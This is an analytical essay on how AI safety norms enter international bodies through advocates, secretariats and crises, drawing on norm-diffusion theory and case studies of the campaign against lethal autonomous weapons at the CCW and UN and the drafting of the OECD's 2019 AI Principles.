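# How AI safety norms enter international bodies through advocates, staff and crises

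## The theory of how norms get into international bodies

A norm is a shared standard of what an actor ought to do, whether or not it is law. AI safety norms aim to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, such as the norm that developers should test a model before release or keep the ability to shut it down. Since the late 2010s, international bodies have put many norms for AI into principles, declarations and recommendations. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) counted 166 such initiatives by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, against 154 by national authorities, using an inventory kept by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states. Most of the resulting texts are soft law, which states have agreed to but are not legally bound by, and there is no central body governing AI.

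Governments adopt these texts, but the wording often comes from others, as with the phrase "meaningful human control". In April 2013 Article 36, a British group that campaigns against harm from weapons, published *Killer Robots*, a critique of UK military policy. The group wanted international law to require that individual attacks be under "meaningful human control". The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, took up the phrase in its paper *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*. By 2025 governments in Geneva were negotiating a draft on autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets by themselves. The draft contained a similar phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter on the talks from Reaching Critical Will.

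It is hard to establish whether a campaign group wrote its words into an intergovernmental document in this case, although it looks that way from the outside. Political scientists developed most of the methods for answering this question by studying older cases, such as votes for women and the ban on landmines.

### The life cycle of a norm

In the standard account, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. They argue that successful norms pass through three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation, with a tipping point between the first two.

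Researchers can't observe a norm directly, but they can observe how governments talk about it, because a government that breaks a norm tends to explain itself. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of American landmines in South Korea. The United States kept justifying the mines, which it would have had no need to do without an emerging norm against them. So a norm can exist while states are still breaking it, and researchers should look for justifications as well as compliance.

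Norms emerge through norm entrepreneurs, the people or organisations who try to persuade others to adopt a new norm. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and set out to persuade armies to treat medics and the wounded as neutrals. He helped to found what became the Red Cross, and his campaign led to the first Geneva Convention. He had to overcome the older view among commanders that captured medical staff and supplies were spoils of war. Entrepreneurs change such views partly by framing, which means naming and describing an issue so that something people took for granted starts to look wrong. They also need an organisation to speak from. Some build their own, as the founders of Greenpeace did. Others work inside an existing body, whose other business then influences the norm. At the World Bank, for example, norms about poverty and basic needs met resistance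 because the bank's many economists could not put numbers on the costs and benefits.

Once advocates have persuaded enough states, a norm reaches a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink conclude from the evidence that this rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach that point. Twenty states gave women the vote between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight did in the next twenty years. The landmine ban spread much faster. About sixty states supported it by May 1997, and 124 signed the Ottawa treaty that December. (Finnemore and Sikkink write "ratified", but ratification came later, state by state.) Which states adopt a norm also matters. A state is "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state, so France and Britain, which made landmines, mattered more than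 a country that had none. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. Not every critical state has to join, however. The norm against landmines spread even though the United States stayed out of the Ottawa treaty.

After the tipping point, governments adopt a norm for a different reason. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage groups at home. In the cascade that followed, countries did so without that pressure. Governments at this stage adopt the norm because others have, and they want to look legitimate abroad and at home, to belong, and to think well of themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink expect states that feel insecure about their standing to be the most eager adopters. Norm entrepreneurs remain active, but as monitors. The Red Cross, for example, taught the Geneva rules to soldiers and publicised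 violations.

In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm. For example, hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote. Habit helps norms reach this stage, and so do the professions, because doctors, lawyers and economists absorb norms in training and carry them into ministries and the staffs of international bodies.

Many norms never reach a tipping point, and the model explains these failures less well than it explains successes. The one-third figure comes mostly from norms that succeeded. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will. They mention a temperance campaign that never reached a tipping point, although it was run by many of the same people as the campaigns for suffrage and against slavery.

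Counting the states that have adopted a norm also requires knowing which norm they adopted. In December 2025 far more than a third of the UN's members voted for the General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), in which the Assembly stresses "the role of humans in the use of force". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025) was disappointed because, in its view, most states wanted to launch treaty negotiations at once and the resolution did not reflect that. Three months earlier, 42 states, roughly a fifth of the UN's membership, had jointly asked the expert group in Geneva to start negotiating from its draft. The norm that humans should have some role in the use of force has perhaps passed the one-third threshold, but judging by the joint statement, the norm that states should negotiate a binding treaty now is still far below it.

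AI is also a difficult fit for the life cycle model, in which states both adopt a norm and have to follow it. A few private companies build the most capable AI systems, and the legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, points out that these companies largely decide what gets built, how quickly and with what safeguards. Norms aimed at companies are therefore close to the main case for AI, but Finnemore and Sikkink deal with firms in a footnote, where they cite Paul Wapner's work on activists who bypassed governments and lobbied polluters directly, as in the campaign against McDonald's clamshell sandwich boxes.

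### Three streams and a crisis

The life cycle describes change over decades, so it does little to explain why a proposal that officials ignored in March reaches a minister in May. To explain such quick shifts, scholars usually turn to the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) deals with how issues reach the top of the US government's agenda.

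Kingdon divides policymaking into three streams, each with its own people and pace. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something government should fix, because of new figures, complaints about an existing programme, or a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government draft, criticise and revise proposals, often for years and often without a particular problem in mind. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of leadership, public mood and organised pressure. The streams are usually unconnected, but occasionally they meet, when officials recognise a problem, a proposal is ready, and leaders have a reason to act. Kingdon calls this a policy window. It closes quickly, and someone has to connect the streams while it is open. He calls that person a policy entrepreneur, a role that overlaps heavily with Finnemore and Sikkink's norm entrepreneur.

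If an AI system causes a serious accident, the accident gives governments a problem to solve, and frightened voters create much of the political pressure to act, but neither determines the remedy. Governments could require incident reports, tests before release or a licence for developers, or they could impose an outright ban. Ministers with three weeks before a summit will choose among the remedies that somebody has already written down, so an advocate who starts drafting after the accident is usually late.

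One known weakness of Kingdon's model is that he studied a single country. International bodies have no electorate, so the politics stream has to mean something else there, such as a change of government in a powerful member or a host country's desire for its summit to produce a result. Another weakness is that it is easy to claim, once a proposal has been adopted, that a policy window was open. Applying the model fairly means looking for proposals that predate the crisis, and for similar crises after which governments did nothing.

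Chesterman goes further than Kingdon, arguing that major change in global institutions "requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency "emerged from the shadows of Hiroshima and Nagasaki". He allows that responses vary, since governments acted swiftly on the ozone layer but still move slowly on climate change, despite a fairly clear scientific consensus. In Kingdon's terms, climate policy has had a recognized problem and proposed solutions for decades but has mostly lacked favorable political conditions.

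The claim that a crisis is necessary is plausible for large new institutions, though too strong. The Universal Postal Union was founded in 1874 without a catastrophe, and the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, which is a long delay if the bombing created the opportunity. The claim is even weaker for new wording, because soft law commits governments to little and they also agree to it in years without a crisis. A crisis probably matters most when a proposal would place a heavy burden on governments, such as a new body, a binding duty, or a limit on an industry that a powerful state wants to protect.

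### Staff, and the states behind them

The permanent staff of an international body, called the secretariat, prepare its meetings, papers and drafts. They do much of the work of turning a problem and a proposal into numbered paragraphs. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Barnett and Finnemore argued that this gives staff power of their own.

They start from Max Weber, the German sociologist of bureaucracy, who argued that officials draw authority from two sources. They act under impersonal rules, which people in modern societies tend to accept as legitimate, and they know things that their political masters do not. Both sources give officials more authority when they look neutral. UN peacekeeping staff work hard not to look like the tool of any great power, because their influence depends on it.

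Staff can use that authority to classify people and activities, settle what words mean, and carry norms from one country to the next. The UN refugee agency's working definition of "refugee", for example, affects decisions about thousands of lives. When UN officials argued that "security" covers individuals as well as states, they widened the range of situations in which the UN could intervene. Staff could plausibly have similar influence over AI, where the definition of an "AI system" or a "serious incident" determines which companies have to report what, and to whom.

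In a negotiation, the staff's largest advantage is probably writing the first draft. Delegates who dislike a paragraph have to object, propose an alternative and find allies, while delegates who can accept it need do nothing, so parts of the first draft tend to survive. Staff also help choose which experts to invite, and experts bring their profession's views with them. Finnemore and Sikkink cite Peter Haas's study of the clean-up of the Mediterranean, in which ecologists persuaded governments to set up new agencies and then to fill them with like-minded ecologists. Researchers can trace hiring through job postings. Staff also arrange the calendar, so they can put a proposal before ministers while it has a good chance of being adopted, or leave it for the next session.

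Secretariat staff also remember which phrases governments accepted last time, while diplomats change posts every few years. This memory is useful in UN drafting because a phrase that has been accepted once is easy to repeat. For example, the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons begins by recalling the Assembly's resolutions of 2023 and 2024, and whoever drafts the next one will be able to reuse the 2025 wording.

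The rival view is that staff do what powerful states want. As Barnett and Finnemore describe them, realists and liberals in international relations, despite their many disagreements, both treat international organisations as tools that states build and operate. On this view, governments would otherwise have no reason to set these bodies up and keep paying for them. A more careful version, principal-agent analysis, allows that staff (the agents) have aims of their own and may quietly work them into what the body does. The states that fund and control the body (its principals) know this, and design budgets, reporting duties and appointments to restrain staff.

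Barnett and Finnemore give three replies. First, they had found no detailed case study in which an international organisation was merely passive. Second, they note that most new international organisations now come out of existing ones, which is odd if only states create them. Third, principal-agent analysis needs an independent account of what staff want. Scholars have usually assumed that staff want bigger budgets and wider responsibilities, but this is wrong in some prominent cases. Many officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe opposed the expansion of their own organisations.

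These are good replies, but the evidence for them comes mostly from bodies with unusual resources. The World Bank lends money and the refugee agency runs camps, while the staff of an AI committee mainly produce documents. Staff autonomy is also hard to detect in a finished draft. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the chairman of the talks on AI principles at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, steered towards a text that the United States could accept. His source is one anonymous interview with a government representative. If the account is right, it fits both theories. Officials whose draft passes almost unchanged look powerful, but they may have already removed everything that Washington would have rejected. The two theories can be told apart only where staff and a principal openly disagreed and the record shows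 who gave way.

Independence does not guarantee good results either. Barnett and Finnemore (2004) stress in *Rules for the World* that officials with independent authority can become absorbed in their own rules and defeat the organisation's purpose.

### Networks and gatekeepers

Most campaigners work outside international secretariats. *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), by Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how they exert influence. Campaign groups, researchers, journalists, foundations and sympathetic officials in several countries share values and exchange information, forming what Keck and Sikkink call a transnational advocacy network. The best-known mechanism in the book is the "boomerang". A group whose own government will not listen sends evidence to allies abroad, who then get their own governments or an international body to put pressure on the first government. These networks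 have little money and cannot use force, so they rely on facts, stories about victims, and holding governments to promises they have already made.

Finnemore and Sikkink summarise the argument that norms spread more easily when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, especially if the chain from cause to harm is short, or when they concern legal equality of opportunity. The chain is very short when a landmine injures a child, and only slightly longer when a weapon picks its own targets. The usual worry about frontier AI models involves a longer and less certain chain, in which a developer skips a test and, months later, a user or system may do great damage. On this theory, AI safety norms should be hard to spread until an incident shortens the chain.

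Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, doubts that a norm's content does much to determine whether it is adopted. He argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that nobody has banned. The law already prohibited poison, which helped campaigners because they could present gas as a kind of poison. On this view, an advocate for an AI norm should find the closest rule that states already accept and extend it. The two accounts are compatible in practice, since campaigners can choose both which harm to show and which existing rule to invoke.

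Before any of this, a cause needs a campaign. The political scientist Charli Carpenter asked why some serious problems attract a global movement while others, no less serious, attract nobody. Her answer, in *"Lost" Causes* (2014), is that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers. In the field of weapons and civilians, these include Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Smaller groups bring them issues. When a leading organisation takes one up, other groups, donors and governments begin to treat it as a real issue. When the leaders decline, it tends to stay small. They consider an issue's merits, but also how well it fits their mandate, their partners and the campaigns they are already running.

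The case of autonomous weapons is consistent with this theory. Specialists created the International Committee for Robot Arms Control around 2009, as Chesterman recounts, and mainstream organisations took up the subject later. Article 36 was well placed to connect the two, with staff on that committee and a seat on the steering committee of the campaign that followed. In 2016, government delegates in Geneva received *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School. But one success that fits the theory does not test it. A test would also need to examine proposals that the gatekeepers rejected, and those leave few traces.

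### Who drafts, who speaks and who decides

A network that has won over its gatekeepers still has to get its norm into an international body's text, and its chances depend on the kind of body. In an intergovernmental body, only states take the final decision. In a multistakeholder body, companies, civil society (campaigns, unions, charities and professional associations) or outside experts take part alongside governments, with or without a vote. These labels are imprecise, so it is better to ask who drafts, who speaks and who decides.

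The expert group on autonomous weapons is a clear intergovernmental case. Its chair gathers the discussion into a "rolling text", which governments then negotiate. Campaigners have observer status, so they may attend and sometimes speak but cannot vote. On 4 March 2026 Jennifer Menninger spoke to the group for a few minutes on behalf of Stop Killer Robots (2026), commenting on the draft by paragraph number. She welcomed the statement that nobody can transfer responsibility to machines, but objected to the phrase "chain of human command and control" because such a chain must always be human anyway. Governments can negotiate over single words. A United Nations transcript shows one delegate responding to edits from Ireland by asking to keep "anticipated", arguing that the law judges a weapon by its expected effects and does not require perfect prediction.

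The International Labour Organization is at the other end, with employers and workers voting alongside governments. Finnemore and Sikkink note that this three-sided structure strongly influences the norms the organization produces. No major body dealing with AI gives companies or unions anything similar. Many AI meetings are called multistakeholder because of who attends. More than 2,000 delegates came to the first summit on military AI in The Hague in 2023, but according to Natorski, the Dutch government had prepared and negotiated the joint text before it began. Only governments sign the declarations at the general AI summits, and in Seoul in 2024 companies made a separate pledge.

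Natorski finds that across forums, outsiders contribute early, through consultations and sometimes a preliminary draft, and states then negotiate among themselves. At the Council of Europe, states held the most sensitive stage without observers because the United States asked for it. Developing countries have defended this arrangement too. The G77, their main negotiating group at the UN, and China insisted that talks on the UN's digital compact be "States-led". Natorski adds that UN officials have been very active in putting AI on the agenda, though only states introduced the resolutions.

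He concludes that states keep the final say. He is plainly right about who signs, but it is less certain that states decide the content. If later amendments start from a preliminary draft, an expert who wrote three paragraphs of that draft may have shaped the result more than a minister who signed the final version. Companies may also matter more than their formal status suggests because they hold most of the technical evidence, an advantage that theories of business power address.

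### Testing for influence

Four questions help to decide whether an advocate influenced an official text: whether the wording matches, whether the timing fits, whether the advocate had access to the draft, and whether states would have agreed to it anyway. By these tests, the evidence that advocates influenced official texts on "meaningful human control" is weaker than the phrase's history first suggests.

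The Geneva draft keeps "human" and "control" but drops "meaningful", the one distinctive word. The General Assembly's resolution omits "control" as well. The more serious loss came earlier, when diplomats began repeating the phrase without Article 36's request for control over individual attacks. UNIDIR noticed that people were already using it to mean control over weapon systems, or over certain of their functions. Article 36 seems to have understood this. Reaching Critical Will reports that in the 2025 talks, Article 36 called both its own phrase and the states' version an "overarching shorthand" that needs specific obligations to give it substance, and credited the draft with supplying some.

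Another difficulty is that the British government spoke of "human control" some weeks before Article 36's paper. On 26 March 2013, Lord Astor, a minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always…be under human control". Another minister repeated the sentence in the Commons that June and credited Lord Astor (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). According to a summary by Stop Killer Robots, Article 36's paper treats the government's commitment as "a positive basis" for discussion. The campaigners added "meaningful" to the government's phrase and tied it to the single attack. Comparing only the 2013 paper with the 2025 draft would therefore wrongly suggest that "human control" began with Article 36.

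Reading a draft gives less access than commenting on it, and commenting gives less than sitting on the group that writes it. Campaigners in Geneva could do the first two. To show that they also changed the text, a researcher would want an earlier draft, a written proposal, and a later draft in which the proposal has replaced the earlier wording.

The hardest question is whether states would have agreed without the advocate, because nobody can rerun the negotiation. The British government told Parliament in 2013 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Promising human control therefore required it to give up very little, and it might have signed such wording without a campaign. Tallberg and colleagues list power, interests, ideas and non-state actors as possible explanations for AI rules, and the first two are enough to explain wording that suits every powerful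 state.

Matching words therefore prove little by themselves. Two texts can share wording because either author copied the other or because both drew on a third source. Ordinary words such as "safe" and "human" will appear in almost any document on the subject. Governments can also adopt a campaign's slogan to avoid meeting its demands. Accounts from the people involved are not neutral, because campaigners want to impress donors and diplomats like to present a text as the work of states. Scholars also tend to start with phrases that succeeded, which makes influence look more common than it is.

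Better evidence comes from a government that opposed a sentence on the record, kept it out of one draft and then accepted it in the next. If no change in its interests explains the shift, somebody persuaded or pressured it, and researchers can try to find out who.

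## The campaign against autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

The campaign against autonomous weapons is the longest-running campaign for an AI norm in an intergovernmental body. In October 2012 several non-governmental organisations met in New York and agreed to work together for a ban. A month later Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report arguing for one. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which later shortened its name to Stop Killer Robots, launched publicly in London in April 2013. The campaign has not yet secured a treaty. On 21 November 2026, after a night of arguing over single words in Geneva, governments agreed to talk for two more years but left open whether the result will be binding.

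### What the campaigners took from mines and lasers

Several of the founders had run a similar campaign before, including Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The first coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, had also worked on landmines. They copied the structure of the landmine coalition, in which many groups repeat one short demand, and they also demanded a ban on a type of weapon rather than regulation of its use. They looked for small and middle-sized governments that would propose the ban in meetings where campaigners have no vote.

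The campaigners also learned from the landmine campaign that governments could negotiate a ban outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. The landmine campaign had first worked through the CCW, whose members tightened their rules on mines in 1996 but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban elsewhere, and they signed one fourteen months later. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions that produced a ban in 2008.

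Blinding lasers offered a different precedent, because the CCW succeeded in banning them. In 1995 its members prohibited lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before such weapons had come into general use. Campaigners concluded that governments can ban a weapon before it has harmed anyone. But the ban required armies to give up very little. The United States had dropped its opposition a few weeks earlier, and the protocol does not cover range-finding or guidance lasers, even if they blind somebody by accident.

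Autonomy is harder to separate from the weapons that armies want to keep. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that a weapon is autonomous because of what it does, not what it looks like. A drone whose pilot makes every decision today could attack by itself after a software update.

### Into the weapons convention

The campaign's issue quickly reached the CCW's agenda. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's independent investigator on unlawful killings, urged states to stop developing lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules. That November the CCW's members decided to hold a meeting on the subject, and they met in May 2014. A formal group of governmental experts began work in 2017.

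This may have happened so quickly partly because the CCW was a safe place for the major military powers to talk. It works by consensus. The chair presents a text, and delegates put disputed words in square brackets and propose alternatives. The chair can adopt the text only if none of the 128 member states objects. As AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* notes, any deal is therefore likely to rest on the lowest common denominator. The rule also covers procedure, so a state can hold up a conference by refusing its agenda, as Russia did in November 2026.

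In November 2019, the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, the first substantial text to be adopted. Members agreed that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, that states should review new weapons for legality, and that machines should not be treated as people. The principles created no obligations that governments had not already accepted, and they do not include the phrase "meaningful human control". But the wording has lasted. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots was still asking states to change the phrase "chain of human command and control", which appears in the principles.

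### A majority in New York

In 2023 Austria raised autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind states, and Austria's first one asked for little more than a report on governments' views. The 2024 resolution mandated talks in New York open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Ninety-six states attended those talks in May 2025, but the next resolution did not mandate another round, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

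States vote on each resolution twice, first in the Assembly's disarmament committee and then in the full Assembly. The totals differ partly because attendance varies. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the higher final count in 2024 to five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, that voted yes only in the full Assembly.

| Year | Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for |
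|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164 |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | vote still to come in late November |

Nearly all of the support was there at the first vote, so these numbers do not show a norm gaining support. The request did change. The 163 states that voted in October 2026 were calling for the negotiation of an instrument, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross, as quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

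The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had by then backed the campaign's demand for years. In October 2023 he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for new international rules by 2026, according to Atlas of Wars. Reports differ on what the deadline required. AP describes it as a deadline for launching negotiations, while Guterres's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said he had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of the year. Governments have missed the deadline as she described it and look certain to miss the one AP describes.

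### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group finished its own text in early September 2026. It included a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, in *Росія не зняла заперечень*, reports that American and Russian delegates spent about fifteen hours amending the draft. They removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. This requirement was close to the human control over each attack that Article 36 had asked for in 2013.

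The CCW's members then met in Geneva from 16 November for the review conference they hold every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority early in the week backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but that by Thursday evening the plan's main provisions were in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". The alternative offered little compromise, because the expert group had been working under a mandate to "consider and formulate" since 2023.

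On Friday afternoon delegates were considering a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight the treaty's supporters made repeated concessions on the wording. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption. At about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed, and states had only to "elaborate" an instrument.

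A drafting record like this is good evidence of influence, in this case an opponent's. The meeting was closed, and Løvold is not neutral, since he works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. But *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) also reports hours of wrangling over a few words and an outcome weakened by Russian opposition. The American role is less clear. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegates had looked for a text everyone could accept.

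The expert group now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Nakamitsu said the path to a treaty was "still open", but campaigners called the mandate watered down. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Farge the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". That seems fair, because the CCW's members had never before agreed to write an instrument on these weapons, but it could still be non-binding.

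### The case against a binding treaty

Russia voted against the first Assembly resolution, and the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* summarises its delegate's explanation. He said that international law already applies in full to autonomous weapons and needs no adapting. He argued that these weapons can be more effective than a human operator, can reduce errors, and have a role in defence and in fighting terrorists, and he objected that the resolution discussed only risks. He also defended the CCW's expert group as the right forum because the states that do the research take part in it and it balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests.

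The United States supported that resolution but opposed any parallel process that would undermine the expert group. In a 2018 paper to the group, it had made a humanitarian case for autonomy, arguing that munitions can disarm themselves if they miss, sensors can help soldiers notice civilians, and automated targeting can make strikes more accurate. By this reasoning, a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Iran abstained in 2023, partly because the text did not clearly define the weapons.

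The public evidence cannot settle whether machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers. The Red Cross committee's main reply is that somebody who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where. That person may then be unable to make the judgements required by the laws of war, under which attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The two sides therefore disagree about whether good average accuracy is enough or a person has to judge each attack.

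Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. A missile-defence system that shoots down rockets under human supervision could remain legal under such rules, so the campaign and its opponents may be closer on scope than the word "ban" suggests.

### Why there is no treaty

Military interest explains much of the opposition to binding rules. Farge counts about 100 countries in favour, with arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel against. Fear of an armed neighbour may matter as much as ambition. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland among the states that abstained in that year's vote. In 2025 all four gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because of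 the threat from Russia. They probably did not want to give up a weapon that Russia would keep.

A state's interests do not always predict its position, however. Ukraine and China both build such weapons and also abstained in 2024, yet Antena 3 lists them among the states that supported a new protocol in November 2026 or were open to one. They may have changed their minds, but supporting a protocol that Russia is going to block also commits them to little.

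Campaigners tend to blame the consensus rule for the lack of a treaty. The rule does explain how "negotiate" became "elaborate", but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the ban on blinding lasers passed under it. The CCW also adopted a protocol on unexploded munitions in 2003, which Antena 3 overlooks when it repeats a claim that the convention has produced no new weapons law in thirty years. That protocol deals mainly with clearing up after a war and bans no weapon. More importantly, a veto in Geneva can still block a treaty because supporters, who have had a majority at the UN General Assembly in New York since 2023, have so far chosen not to start negotiations there. Stop Killer Robots called the 2025 resolution a "modest approach" that tried to support the expert group without prejudging its work.

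Disputes over definitions look more like a symptom of states' reluctance to negotiate than a cause of it. In 2018 China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that killed indiscriminately and that nobody could switch off, which hardly any army would want. The experts agreed on a definition in September 2026, but Russia was no readier to negotiate two months later.

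The campaign has also lacked a shocking event. The best-known possible case is from Libya, where UN investigators reported in 2021 that drones capable of autonomous attack had hunted retreating fighters the year before. They did not establish that a drone had chosen its own target or killed anyone that way. Proving autonomy will be a recurring problem, because a strike by an autonomous drone looks much like one by a remotely piloted drone, and the evidence is in the attacker's software. An atrocity might still make it harder for states to object to a ban. But states banned blinding laser weapons without one, so a shock is not necessary when the weapon matters little to the states that have to give it up.

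Among attempts to create AI norms, this campaign comes closest to isolating the effect of powerful states' consent. It had experienced advocates, a major gatekeeper in Human Rights Watch, a draft under discussion, and the support of the Secretary-General, the Red Cross, the pope and most governments. AI companies were marginal because the talks concern what armies may do. Without the major military powers, these advantages were enough to put the subject on the agenda, keep it there for thirteen years and supply some of the vocabulary, but not to create any new legal duties.

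Supporters could still leave the CCW, as Løvold urges. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions show that a treaty can last without the largest producers. In the committee's 2023 session, 161 states voted for the resolution supporting the landmine ban and 139 for the one supporting the cluster munitions ban. But Britain and France, whose signatures mattered greatly to the landmine ban, both preferred a non-binding agreement on autonomous weapons in November 2026, according to the Guardian's account, as reported by Antena 3. The same account describes European states as supporting a new protocol or open to one.

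## The OECD secretariat and the AI Principles, 2016 to 2024

Governments at the OECD agreed on principles for AI in only a year. The organisation's digital policy committee decided in May 2018 to form an expert group, and on 22 May 2019 ministers adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI. By then the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons had lasted five years. The OECD process is a good case for studying what permanent staff can do because it began without a mass campaign or an accident.

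The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems and five recommendations to governments. A Recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adopt one commit politically to doing their best to follow it. National officials negotiate the text in committees, with support from the secretariat in Paris. The OECD's Council then decides whether to adopt it. The Council is made up of ambassadors from the member states, and once a year ministers sit in their place.

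### From a conference to a standard

The OECD held a Technology Foresight Forum on AI in 2016 and a conference called "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies" in 2017. It also published research on AI, its economic and social effects, and what governments were already doing about it. The OECD's official reason for negotiating a standard was that this work had demonstrated "the need to shape a stable policy environment at the international level".

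The early work also framed the subject in economic terms. The OECD presented trust as a condition for people to adopt AI, and safety as one source of that trust. The preamble to the 2019 text refers to turning trustworthiness into a "competitive parameter in the global marketplace". Digital economy officials could accept that argument more easily than a warning about catastrophe.

When the committee formed the expert group in May 2018, it already planned to have a draft Recommendation in 2019, so the experts worked to a deadline. They met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai that February. According to the OECD, their published paper sets out a common understanding of what an AI system is and describes the stages of its life from design to operation. The committee wrote a draft based on the group's final document,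 consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the text at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019.

The public record does not name the people who drafted these documents, but later practice gives some idea of what the staff did. Under the OECD's 2024 rules for its AI expert groups, staff prepare the agendas, keep the records, draft the reports and present them to the committee, and nominate the co-chairs after consulting member countries. A 2020 OECD work plan gave the secretariat about three weeks to draft one group's progress report. If the 2018 group worked the same way, as is likely, staff wrote the first version of the document on which the committee based its draft.

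AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that all 36 member countries adopted the text, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Public Finance Focus' *AI ‘must put people first’* (2019) noted that the European Commission backed the principles and that they would be on the agenda when the G20, a group of large economies, met in Japan. In June the G20's leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's. China, India and Russia, which had not signed the OECD text, thereby endorsed much of its content.

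### Who was in the expert group

The OECD's list of participants names 55 members and shows which government or advisory body each belonged to.

| Sector | Members | Route into the group |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 33 | 31 in national delegations, 2 from the European Commission |
| Business | 9 | 4 through the business advisory body, 5 invited |
| Academia and research | 5 | All invited |
| Civil society | 4 | 2 through the civil society advisory body, 2 invited |
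| Labour | 2 | Through the trade union advisory body |
| Technical community | 1 | Through the internet technical advisory body |
| International bodies | 1 | An invited UNESCO official |

Some people fit more than one row. Six members of national delegations worked at universities or research institutes, and counting them under academia instead would give 27 in government and 11 in academia. Another 17 people contributed without being members.

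On either count governments held about half the seats or more, so they and the outsiders wrote the principles together. Business had more seats than civil society and labour combined, and its nine members included people from IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI. Only 20 of the 36 member countries had a national delegate in the group, though the other 16 could still object in the committee. None of the six non-members that signed in 2019 had a delegate, so they adopted a text that others had written.

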